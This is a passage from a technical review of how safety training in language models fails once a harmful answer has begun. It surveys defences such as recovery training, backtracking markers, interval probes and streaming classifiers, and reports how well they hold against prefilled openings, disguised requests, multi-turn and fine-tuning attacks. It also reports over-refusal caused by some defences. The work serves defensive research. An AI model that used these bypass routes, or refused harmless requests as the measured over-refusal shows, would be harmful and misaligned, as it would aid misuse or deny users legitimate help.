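The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose the next token is either a refusal word or something else. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal word a 95% probability and the base model gives it 10%, D is about 2.0. If they give it 2% and 1%, D is about 0.004. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once the text was harmful, the safety-trained model's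 predictions were similar to the base model's.

The researchers then prefilled Llama's response with the start of each harmful answer and let the model continue. It almost never answered harmfully without an opening, but did so 42% of the time after five tokens and 57% after 40. If harmful text acted only as evidence for refusing, a longer opening should have made refusal more likely, so the opening's commitment to answering evidently outweighed that evidence. The other 43% of continuations after 40 tokens were harmless, so safety training still had some effect at that depth.

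Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that begins with bomb instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model receives scores for its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings to learn from. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it, so training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by changing only the probability of its first token. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests, even if the rest of the harmful answer is almost certain to follow once the first token appears.

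### Recovery training

Their remedy, often called recovery training, adds examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then refuses. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The training minimises the average of

−0.2 × log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) − 0.8 × log p(y | x′)

where x′ is a harmless request and y is the original model's answer to it. The second term keeps ordinary behaviour from drifting. Half the time k is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The model learns to produce the refusal but not the harmful opening.

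For a request to threaten a neighbour, a training example might read "Dear neighbour, you will regret I cannot help with threats." The refusal begins mid-sentence, which makes the result ungrammatical, as in the researchers' own example. Haiku tended to finish a sentence before refusing, whereas this training rewards breaking off anywhere.

With only 256 harmful examples, the results changed sharply:

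| Harmful opening | Harmful answers, original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training made the model only slightly less useful. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. A user still sees the harmful opening, followed by a refusal.

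These openings are shorter than the longest ones used in training, and the next section covers much deeper tests. Protection was also weaker against attacks that search for a string of characters to add to the prompt, which still succeeded on 18% of the instructions, down from 37%. Someone who can retrain the model on harmful examples can still undo much of its safety training.

### A refusal at every position

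Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct rarely refuses late in a response. Across 800 queries using six kinds of attack, the model produced refusal words in 480 responses, and in 478 of those the words came within the first five tokens.

A recovery example teaches the switch to refusal at only one point in a harmful answer. Decoupled refusal training, the method Yuan and colleagues propose, keeps that lesson and adds another at every position:

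loss = −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) − Σ log p("sorry" | x, first t − 1 tokens of h)

The sum covers every position t in the harmful answer. In the threatening letter, "sorry" is the target after "Dear", after "Dear neighbour", and so on. A 200-token answer provides 200 such targets. The user sees whatever the model wrote before it switched, then an apology.

In Llama-3-70B, the six attacks had an average success rate of 70.6% with standard safety training and 8.8% with the new method. Average scores for maths, knowledge and general helpfulness were 81.9 and 81.4 respectively. In the version that Meta had already tuned for chat, the method cut attack success from 34.9% to 2.2%, but helpfulness fell from 89.3 to 87.0. These helpfulness tests are a weak measure of over-refusal because few of their questions look dangerous.

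The extra lessons seem to make attacks less likely to succeed. When attackers presented a request as plain text to complete, they succeeded 4% of the time against this method and 25% against recovery training. When they disguised requests as programming tasks, they succeeded 21.5% of the time against this method and at least 73% against every other method tested.

It is less clear what the model has learned. Every harmful answer in the training data follows a harmful request, so a model could do well by checking the request again at each position, without judging its own text. Finding out whether the model judges the request or its own text would require harmful text that follows a harmless request.

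### Discarding the answer so far

With either method, the harmful opening stays on the screen. The reset marker that Zhang and colleagues introduced removes it, and they trained models to use the marker in two stages. For the first, they used a safety classifier to find openings that were already unsafe, then minimised

−log p(reset marker, safe answer | x, unsafe opening) − log p(safe answer | x)

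In the threatening letter example, the model learns to follow "Dear neighbour, you will regret" with the marker and a refusal. This stage had little effect, as Llama-3-8B reset only 0.2% of its answers to harmful prompts.

The second stage trained the model to favour one answer over another in each pair. In some pairs, the better answer started unsafely, reset and became safe, while the worse one stayed unsafe. In others, the better answer was safe throughout, while the worse one started safely, reset and became unsafe. After this training, Llama reset 49.9% of its answers.

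| Model | Unsafe answers, standard training | With resets | Conversation score out of 10, standard training | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 |

With prefilled openings, the share of Llama's answers that were harmful fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. An attack designed to suppress the marker still succeeded 21% of the time, and another automated attack succeeded 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider this far from adequate.

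Llama reset half its answers, although the model with standard training gave unsafe answers only about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess to false alarms. They do not discuss the possibility that the training may also encourage the model to start badly and then reset, since some of the preferred answers begin with harmful text. The safety scores can't rule this out because they cover only the text that remains after a reset.

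Resets add about one second to the user's wait on harmful prompts, on average, and almost never happen on ordinary tasks. An operator can make them rarer by subtracting a fixed amount from the marker's score at every step. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of a reset by e⁵, or about 148. This removed most of the delay and kept safety similar, but subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

Applying this penalty resembles raising a person's change-of-mind bound, though the comparison is an inference. Both make reversals rarer without changing the evidence. But the penalty applies separately at each token, while the human bound applies to a running total of evidence.

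### Rewriting only the harmful passage

If one sentence in several pages is offensive, a reset wastes nearly everything. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to repair the passage instead. The model writes a marker, repeats the harmful passage, writes a second marker and gives a replacement. The training maximises

log p(backtrack marker, harmful passage, replace marker, safe passage, rest of answer | x, answer so far)

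Suppose an answer about baking reads "Bread needs time to rise. Only an idiot would rush it." The model would mark and repeat the second sentence, replace it with "It is best not to rush it", and continue. The user sees the polite version in the finished answer, with the rest unchanged.

The training questions were not obviously harmful, so the model couldn't rely on the request to find the problem. Finding it was closer to judging the text itself than anything recovery training requires.

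In a test of Gemma 2 9B on 100 answers that turned toxic partway, the standard model continued harmfully in 52% of cases, a version trained to reset in 45%, and a version trained with BSAFE in 9%. The comparison with resetting is uncertain because the paper credits that baseline to Qi and colleagues, whose method does not discard any text. Testers wrote the start of every harmful passage, so the results do not show how often the model would correct harmful text it had started itself.

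BSAFE scored almost the same as the standard model in maths, but it lost quality in ways these tests didn't measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data made the same way as BSAFE's. A judge preferred its answers to the standard model's only 28% of the time. Sel and colleagues attribute this to generic, lower-quality answers in the training data.

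### Naming the violation and stepping back

Their own method avoids repeating the harmful passage by having the model write one marker for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. After "Only an idiot would rush it.", the model might write the markers for "toxic" and "back 7", then continue with the next piece of advice. The method used about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE.

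The software holds back a small amount of text so that it can delete the passage before the user sees it. If the passage is longer than that, the user would presumably see some of it vanish. The deleted words stay in the model's context.

For the initial training, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers that the model had written itself. The original continuation then served as the correct one:

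loss = −log p(violation type, back X, rest of original answer | x, answer so far, inserted passage)

(The paper's formula omits the inserted passage from the input, but the model would then have nothing to delete.) After the model was trained on this data, its answers won 49.4% of comparisons with the standard model's.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own answers and another language model, the critic, scored them:

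| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer, no backtracking | +1 |
| Harmful answer, no backtracking | −1 |
| Harmful passage removed, good continuation | +1 |
| Harmful passage removed, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless passage removed | −0.5 |

As with the safe and risky targets in the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, the payoffs imply how sure the model should be. Let q be the probability that a passage is harmful, and suppose that every correction succeeds and the rest of the answer is safe. Stepping back pays more on average when

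q − 0.5(1 − q) > (1 − q) − q

which simplifies to q > 3/7, or about 43%. If only half the corrections succeed, the threshold rises to 52%. In the human experiment, people changed direction only when the chance that their first choice was wrong exceeded 51–61%, depending on the participant. If corrections are reliable, these rewards therefore favour turning back somewhat sooner than people do.

A corrected violation also earns the same reward as a clean answer, so the rewards do little to discourage harmful text once a model reliably corrects itself. One test fits this concern. The trained model gave harmful answers to 1% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers blocked the backtracking markers, the rate rose to 18%, compared with 24% for a model with standard training. When they blocked the markers only in the middle of answers, the rate was 7%. Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest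 that the training also makes the model less likely to write harmful text at all, but most of the improvement seems to depend on removing it afterwards.

For Llama 3 8B, the method cut harmful answers from 27% to 1% on direct requests, and from 81% to 3% when attackers placed harmful text partway through an answer. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 0.3 points. With a critic that was right only 82% of the time, the models tested still gave harmful answers to only 2–4% of direct requests.

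### Deciding first, in writing

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *ShallowDefend*. They argue that if the first few tokens determine the rest of an answer, safety training should put an explicit decision there. Their models write an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. For the threatening letter, the model might write that the user wants to frighten a neighbour, followed by "refuse" and a polite reply. A developer could hide the assessment, but the user would still have to wait for it.

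The method is meant for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The researchers know which training conversations are harmful, so the reward can be a simple rule:

reward = 1 if the final decision matches the conversation's label and a reply follows, otherwise 0

They trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. The two over-refusal columns come from separate sets of harmless requests, many of which look dangerous:

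| Model | Safe replies | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |

Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but over-refusal roughly doubled for Llama and more than tripled for Qwen. Over-refusal on ordinary requests is probably far lower than the measured rates. General knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed.

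The written decision controls the reply. Removing the decision step made Llama do worse against human-written attacks than the original model, while removing the assessment reduced safety much less. Forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training. But overwriting the decision could also make replies less safe, so anyone who can prefill the answer might also be able to choose the decision.

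The assessment could help in a case like Haiku's, because a model that restates a disguised request could recognise it before committing to a response. This inference assumes that the assessment shapes the decision rather than justifying one already made. The same doubt applies to reasoning models.

### Why safety training stays shallow

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that shallow alignment comes from the training process. Training adjusts a model using gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Bach and colleagues say gradients are weaker for later tokens, so safety training leaves more of the base model's preferences in place there.

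Bach and colleagues look for the leftovers by finding base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words. Their existence proves little, because each model's probabilities must add up to one, so whenever two models differ, each must favour some tokens more than the other does. These tokens were more common at the start of answers than later, which is not what incomplete learning at later positions would suggest. Bach and colleagues attribute the early peak to competition between the two models' preferences.

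Their intervention is more informative. At every step, they lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the models:

new score = safety-trained score − α × (base score − safety-trained score)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. With prefilled openings of four tokens, the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and results on other tests mostly changed little. The penalty only amplifies differences that training had already produced, so the safety training must have had some effect beyond the opening.

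Running two models at once is expensive, so the researchers also trained the penalty into a single model. Results with longer prefilled openings were uneven:

| Model | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama 2, recovery training did almost as well, at 0.8%.

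That result suggests that missing examples are a large part of the problem. If later positions were inherently hard to train, a few hundred examples of late refusals should not have helped so much. Weak gradients may also have a simpler cause. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal starts at 5%, the gradient is 0.95. Once "I cannot" is in place, the next word may already have a probability of 95%, which leaves a gradient of 0.05. Training would then have little effect on the rest of a refusal because the base model already predicts it well. Qi and colleagues found that it does when they supplied the opening words.

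### Models that write in any order

Diffusion models fill in blanks in any order, so the first tokens they write don't have to come first in the answer. Each round of filling in blanks is called a denoising step.

In *Beyond Token Positions*, researchers placed a phrase agreeing to a harmful request at different points in a blank 128-token answer, before the model had filled in anything. They then counted harmful answers from two safety-trained diffusion models:

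| Position of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start of the answer | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| One-eighth of the way through | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| One-quarter | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three-quarters | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The phrase's position still mattered, but in LLaDA even a phrase near the end of the response made harmful answers far more common. An ordinary model would have written most of its answer by that point.

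To measure the effect of timing, the researchers fixed a single refusal word at different steps, provided it was already the model's top candidate for some blank. Fixing the word in the earliest steps made the base models safer, but doing so after about the eighth step had little effect. They call this sensitivity to timing shallow-step alignment.

Harmful answers often came close to being refusals. In 98% of LLaDA's harmful answers, a refusal word was at some point the top candidate for one of the first 16 positions, but the model fixed one in place only 4% of the time. The refusal signal lasted about 7 steps on average, compared with 21 in safe answers. The 98% may overstate how often the model nearly refused, because the researchers chose the refusal words statistically. Dream's list, for example, includes "really" and "information".

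Their decoding method locks in a refusal word once its probability has stayed above a threshold for three steps in a row. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of harmful answers from 28.75% to 23.25% in LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% in Dream. Maths scores hardly changed.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, used training instead. They hid random tokens in harmful answers and taught models to fill every blank with the marker that normally ends a text. In "Dear neighbour, you will ___ ___", both blanks would become end markers. For safe answers, the models learned to restore the original words. The loss is the usual one for these models, with only the targets changed:

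loss = −(1/λ) × Σ log p(target | request, partly hidden answer)

The sum is over the hidden positions, and λ is the fraction of tokens hidden. Because λ varies at random, training includes examples of stopping at every stage of writing.

An attack that gives the model a harmful text with gaps to fill succeeded against LLaDA 82.9% of the time before this training and 1.3% afterwards. The success rate of attacks using prefilled openings fell from 69.6% to 1.9%. The model's score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general ability and from 41.4 to 40.6 on maths, but rose from 32.6 to 35.0 on coding. Jeung and colleagues report no over-refusal on XSTest, where ShallowDefend increased it.

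The user may see an answer stop without an apology or explanation. The probability of the end marker also signals harm at each step. If it is high enough at the first step, the software can stop before showing anything. This made refusals up to 19 times faster.

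## Asking the model again at intervals: Any-Depth Alignment

Recovery training changes a model's weights so that it can break off a harmful answer by itself. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, leave the weights alone and have the surrounding software interrupt the model instead. (They are a different team from the one behind the reset marker.)

Chat software puts a few fixed tokens between a user's message and the reply to mark where the assistant's turn begins. They usually include a word for the speaker, such as "assistant" or "model". When a safety-trained model refuses a request, the refusal normally comes straight after these turn-opening tokens. The method inserts them again while an answer is under way:

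1. The model writes until it reaches a checkpoint, for instance every 100 tokens.
2. The software makes a temporary copy of the text so far and adds the turn-opening tokens to the end of the copy.
3. It checks the copy for signs of harm.
4. If it finds any, it stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original answer continues with no trace of the check.

The check comes in two versions. In "rethinking", the model adds up to 20 tokens to the copy, and the software searches them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". If a threatening letter so far reads "Dear neighbour, you will regret", the model might continue the copy with "I can't help with threats", and the user would receive that refusal. In the probe version, a linear probe uses the hidden state at one of the inserted tokens to classify the text as harmful or harmless, and the model writes nothing extra.

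### Why these tokens might carry a judgement

The researchers base their explanation on shallow safety alignment. Training repeatedly rewards a model for refusing right after the tokens that open its turn, so the model learns to gather evidence of harm at those tokens. It could do the same later in an answer if the tokens appeared again, but in ordinary generation they don't.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful conversations and cut the answers to 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they recorded the hidden state at the last written token and, in a copy of the text, at an inserted turn-opening token. Probes on the inserted token classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly and beat probes on the last written token in every family of models tested.

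The two readings also changed differently with depth. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers reduced the hidden states to two dimensions and fitted a simple classifier. Harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt. Further into the answer, they became easier to tell apart at the inserted token and harder at the last written one. Reducing the hidden states to two dimensions discards most of them, so this is better evidence that the trend exists than of how large it is.

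Harm does not vanish from the ordinary tokens, though. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, measured how strongly hidden states in the same model pointed toward refusal words, such as "sorry", and toward harm words, such as "dangerous". These are the averages for 383 requests in which a short agreeing opening led to a harmful answer, in standard deviations above the level for harmless text:

| Signal | Start of the opening | End of the opening | While the model writes |
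|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Harm | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |

The refusal signal nearly disappears, while most of the harm signal remains. Harmful text scores about one standard deviation higher than harmless text on this measure, but the two still overlap heavily. This may be why the last written token is a poor place to read the harm signal.

An extra pass through the layers can't fully explain the clearer reading. A line break also provides one, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted a line break instead, harmful and harmless text were harder to separate than with any turn-opening token. They also traced seven refusal-related features in Gemma 2 on one harmful prompt. These were almost inactive throughout the harmful answer and became active at the inserted tokens.

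A rival explanation is that the insertion works by breaking the flow of the text. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a short agreeing opening and then overwrote its hidden state at the start of the answer. Using the average state from the end of harmful prompts restored refusal to 100%, but so did using the average from harmless prompts, so the inserted state did not need to carry any sign of harm. Kwon also blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the opening. This reduced harmful continuations even in a model without safety training, from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere had no effect. The opening therefore seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text.

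By inference, turn-opening tokens could restore refusals just by returning the model to the point where it is about to answer an openly harmful request, without the model having to judge its own text. The probe's accuracy does not rule this out, because its harmful examples were answers to harmful requests. But the improvement with depth suggests that the answer contributes something, since the request stays the same.

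### How refusal falls with depth

Testing whether a model will refuse deep into a response requires long harmful openings, which safety-trained models rarely write. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave other models the first part of each answer and checked the next 50 tokens each model wrote for a refusal phrase.

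On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, supplying the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models. For Gemma 2 9B, the table shows the range of refusal rates across four sets of requests after a 500-token opening. It also shows the rate of false alarms on harmless requests from XSTest and the average success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompt, which try to draw out a harmful answer without supplying its opening.

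| Defence | Refusals after 500 tokens | False alarms, XSTest | Adversarial prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | – | 76.5% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | – | 62.5% |
| Self-reflection | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 19.5% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

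Self-reflection means asking the model whether its previous response was harmful. Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are separate models that classify the text.

Refusing about half the time after 500 harmful tokens is a partial success, since recovery training used harmful openings of at most 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as pushing the point of failure deeper. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), recovery training protected Llama 2 well against harmful openings but poorly against harmful text inserted at random points in an answer.

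The probe's refusal rate stayed close to 100% in every open model tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Rethinking depended more on how well the model's makers had trained it to refuse. Its refusal rate exceeded 95% on most of the well-trained models but was lower on a DeepSeek model. The probe still worked on that model, so a model may represent harm clearly without having learned to refuse.

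Anthropic does not expose Claude Sonnet 4's hidden states, so the researchers could test only rethinking on it. They approximated the inserted tokens by adding another assistant turn. Without rethinking, the refusal rate fell below 25% after a 100-token opening on AdvBench, and to between 0 and 15% at greater depths across the four sets. With rethinking, the rate stayed at 90% or more throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer Claude models may behave differently.

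Searching for refusal phrases is a crude way to score these tests. A model that switches to harmless text counts as a failure, and so does one that refuses after the 50-token window. In rethinking, the list of phrases is also part of the defence, so if a model refuses in unusual words, the software doesn't detect the refusal and lets the harmful answer continue.

### False alarms and running cost

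On seven standard tests of maths, coding, reasoning and knowledge, the probe raised false alarms on between 0 and 1.8% of Gemma's answers. These figures, like those for XSTest, exclude Gemma's own refusals. Gemma refuses 14.0% of the XSTest requests without the probe, so with it the total refused or flagged would be between 14.0% and 14.4%.

This is better than the validation accuracy alone would suggest. Suppose each check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging harmless text, and the errors are independent. An answer of 500 tokens with a check every 25 tokens has 20 chances to go wrong:

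1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured rates are far lower, so errors on harmless text must either be rarer than that or occur repeatedly in the same few answers. Frequent checking still requires a very low error rate per check.

A check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 megabytes of memory, regardless of the answer's length, because the copy reuses the model's earlier computations. Writing one more token takes about as much. Checking every 100 tokens therefore adds roughly 1% to the time. An external classifier of similar size has to process the whole text, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer. Rethinking takes more computation than the probe because it adds up to 20 tokens per check. The model writes up to 20% more with checks every 100 tokens, and up to 80% more with checks every 25.

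Wider spacing saves computation but lets more harmful text through, because a harmful passage that starts just after a checkpoint can run for almost 100 tokens before the next one. Fixed intervals are also predictable. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a defence that checks a random 20% of steps. In the paper's tests, checking during writing was substantially more effective than checking the finished answer once. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a variant for reasoning models that checks whether the text is harmful after every 32 tokens.

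### Adversarial prompts and further training

Zhang and colleagues say that the probe matches or outperforms strong external classifiers on adversarial prompts. Their results support this for Llama Guard but less so for Granite Guardian, which let fewer attacks through than the probe in nine of ten comparisons (five models on two sets of requests). The probe does use less computation than Granite Guardian and raise fewer false alarms. Rethinking did badly on models with weaker safety training, such as Ministral 8B, where 60% of AdvBench attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as defeated if any check raises an alarm, even if the user has already seen some harmful text.

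Developers often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, which can weaken its safety training. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. The probe still detected more than 99% of these cases after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning on harmful answers lowered the probe's detection rate to about 90% on Gemma, but it stayed near 100% on Llama 2.

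The results for adversarial prompts were less reassuring. After 500 steps of the ordinary fine-tuning, one kind of attack succeeded on 50% of requests to Gemma despite the probe, up from 2% before. Fine-tuning on harmful answers never raised the figure above 20%. On Llama 2, no attack got past the probe more than 18% of the time after either kind of fine-tuning.

The source of the probe's training data may help explain the difference. The harmful examples came from a GPT model that the researchers had trained to comply, as did the long openings in the depth tests. The probe could partly be detecting the style of that text, such as its very detailed numbered steps. With adversarial prompts, the model under attack writes the harmful text itself, and fine-tuning may change the style of that text. This is a conjecture, and the probe must detect more than style, because it did well on adversarial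 prompts before fine-tuning.

The researchers also did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to avoid it. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which attackers with access to a model's internals reliably hid unsafe states from probes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can turn the checks off.

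### A retest with openings from another source

Yang and colleagues tested the method again in November 2026, as a competitor to their own. Their 500-token openings came from a version of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed, and a classifier judged whether each continuation was harmful. The retest therefore changed both the source of the openings and the reliance on refusal phrases. The table gives the share of harmful continuations across three sets of requests:

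| Model | No defence | Recovery training | Rethinking | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0–90.4% | 56.0–66.0% | 3.0–14.5% | 0–0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.8–90.7% | not tested | 5.0–32.7% | 0–2.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83.0–91.7% | 4.0–18.2% | 0% | 1.0–5.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 90.6–94.0% | not tested | 0.3–3.1% | 6.9–8.9% |

The protection mostly held after the change, which is evidence against the idea that the probe detects only one model's style. Recovery training worked much better on Qwen3.5 than on Llama, so it does not fail at depth on every model.

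The low rate of false alarms did not survive as well. Two language models, WildGuard and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether answers to XSTest's harmless requests were refusals. Each cell gives the result without the probe, then with it:

| Model | Refusals according to WildGuard | Refusals according to DeepSeek | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% → 8.4% | 6.8% → 6.8% | 84% → 84% |
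| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% → 21.2% | 2.8% → 3.2% | 94% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0% → 40.8% | 4.4% → 4.8% | 94% → 86% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% → 60.4% | 9.2% → 12.8% | 94% → 85% |

The judges disagree too much for either figure to be a reliable estimate, possibly because the probe cuts answers off partway. One judge may count a truncated answer as a refusal and the other as an attempt to help. The lost maths marks suggest that at least some harmless answers did stop early. On a harder set of maths problems, Qwen3.5's score fell from 92% to 80%.

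Most of the damage occurs on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, for which no ready-made probe existed. Yang and colleagues trained new probes with the original code, but had less reason than the method's inventors to tune them well. Still, an operator who adopts the method for a new model would be in much the same position.

### When one check at the start is enough

Checking midway may be unnecessary for the long openings that make up most of these tests. A language model processes text in order, so its answer can't change the hidden states at the prompt. Kwon trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, and it gave high harm scores, averaging 0.91 to 0.98, to requests that models went on to answer after an agreeing opening. The requests were openly harmful, and a single check before the answer could have blocked them.

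Disguised requests are harder to detect from the prompt alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, identified the disguised bomb request only after restating it. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), probes on the last prompt token caught at least 99% of the plain requests in AdvBench, but did worse when an adversarial prompt surrounded the harmful request. Lowering the probes' threshold would have caught more of these requests but caused more false alarms on XSTest.

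Yang and colleagues' method shows the risk of relying on the first reading. It records the refusal and harm signals just before the answer begins, and pushes the hidden states back toward refusal if those signals later fade. It does nothing if the first reading shows too little risk. Yang and colleagues tested it on 100 conversations in which an attacker built up to a harmful request over several turns, then supplied a long opening for the answer. The method never switched on in 16 of them, and 13 of those 16 ended in harmful answers, compared with only one of the other 84. Repeated checks of the answer might have caught some of the 13, but Yang and colleagues did not try Any-Depth Alignment on these conversations.

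### A fresh reading and a running total

Unlike the 2009 model of human reversals, Any-Depth Alignment carries no running balance of evidence from one check to the next. If the probe puts the chance of harm at 45%, 48% and then 49%, and the threshold is 50%, the answer continues as though every reading had been zero. (Classifiers that score every token can combine their scores in other ways.)

Psychologists have a similar model of human choice, called extrema detection. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (2020), Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues describe a decision-maker who judges each piece of evidence alone, acts on the first one that is strong enough, and forgets the rest. In standard experiments, this strategy can be mistaken for keeping a running total of the evidence. Using a task designed to distinguish the two strategies,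 Stine and colleagues confirmed that all but one of their participants added up evidence over a prolonged period.

Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, reached a similar conclusion from data on monkeys, rats and humans. In one experiment, two monkeys watched seven bursts of motion and judged the overall direction. On about 3,700 trials, the strongest burst pointed one way and the seven bursts added together pointed the other way. Both monkeys chose the direction of the total more often than not.

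The method only partly resembles extrema detection, because each of its checks covers the whole text so far. Suppose the log-odds of harm start at −3 and each of four passages adds 1. A running total ends at +1, which means a 73% chance of harm. A detector that scores each passage separately and needs a score of 2 never reacts. A check of the whole text can also reach +1, provided the model combines the passages properly, and it doesn't need a stored total because the earlier passages are still in the text.

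A fresh reading has an advantage over a running total when later words change the meaning of earlier ones. If a threat turns out to be a line in a play, a running total still includes the points added for the threat until contrary evidence cancels them. A fresh reading can give the line no weight. It can also detect danger in steps that looked innocent until the last one revealed their purpose. The 2009 model can't explain human reversals that come from reinterpreting earlier evidence in this way.

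The probe also lacks a counterpart to the human change-of-mind bound, because it applies the same classifier at every depth. Stopping a response after 2,000 tokens takes no more evidence than stopping it after 50, even though a false alarm after 2,000 tokens wastes far more work.

Each reading may not be a fresh judgment, because the copy saves time by reusing the hidden states that the model computed while writing the answer. If commitment to the answer made the model represent its own text as less harmful, that distortion could carry over into the check. Researchers could test this by having the model process the same text again as a quotation in a user's message and comparing the probe's readings. A difference is plausible, because Khullar and colleagues found a bias in models judging their own output.

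## Classifiers that score a response as it is written

Any-Depth Alignment checks an answer at intervals, and each check ignores the results of earlier ones. A streaming classifier scores the answer at every token and can stop it at any point, so its designers have to decide how to combine the scores and how much evidence of harm justifies a stop.

Anthropic has published two generations of classifiers designed to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used two fine-tuned language models. One read the user's prompt before the answer began. The other read only the answer, and stopped it as soon as the score at any token passed a threshold. To produce the training data, another language model wrote example questions and answers for each rule in a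 "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that name permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype, a practice called red teaming. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

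An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. It covered only chemical weapons. In tests with automated attacks, it blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. Paid attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version, not on the one with the low refusal rate.

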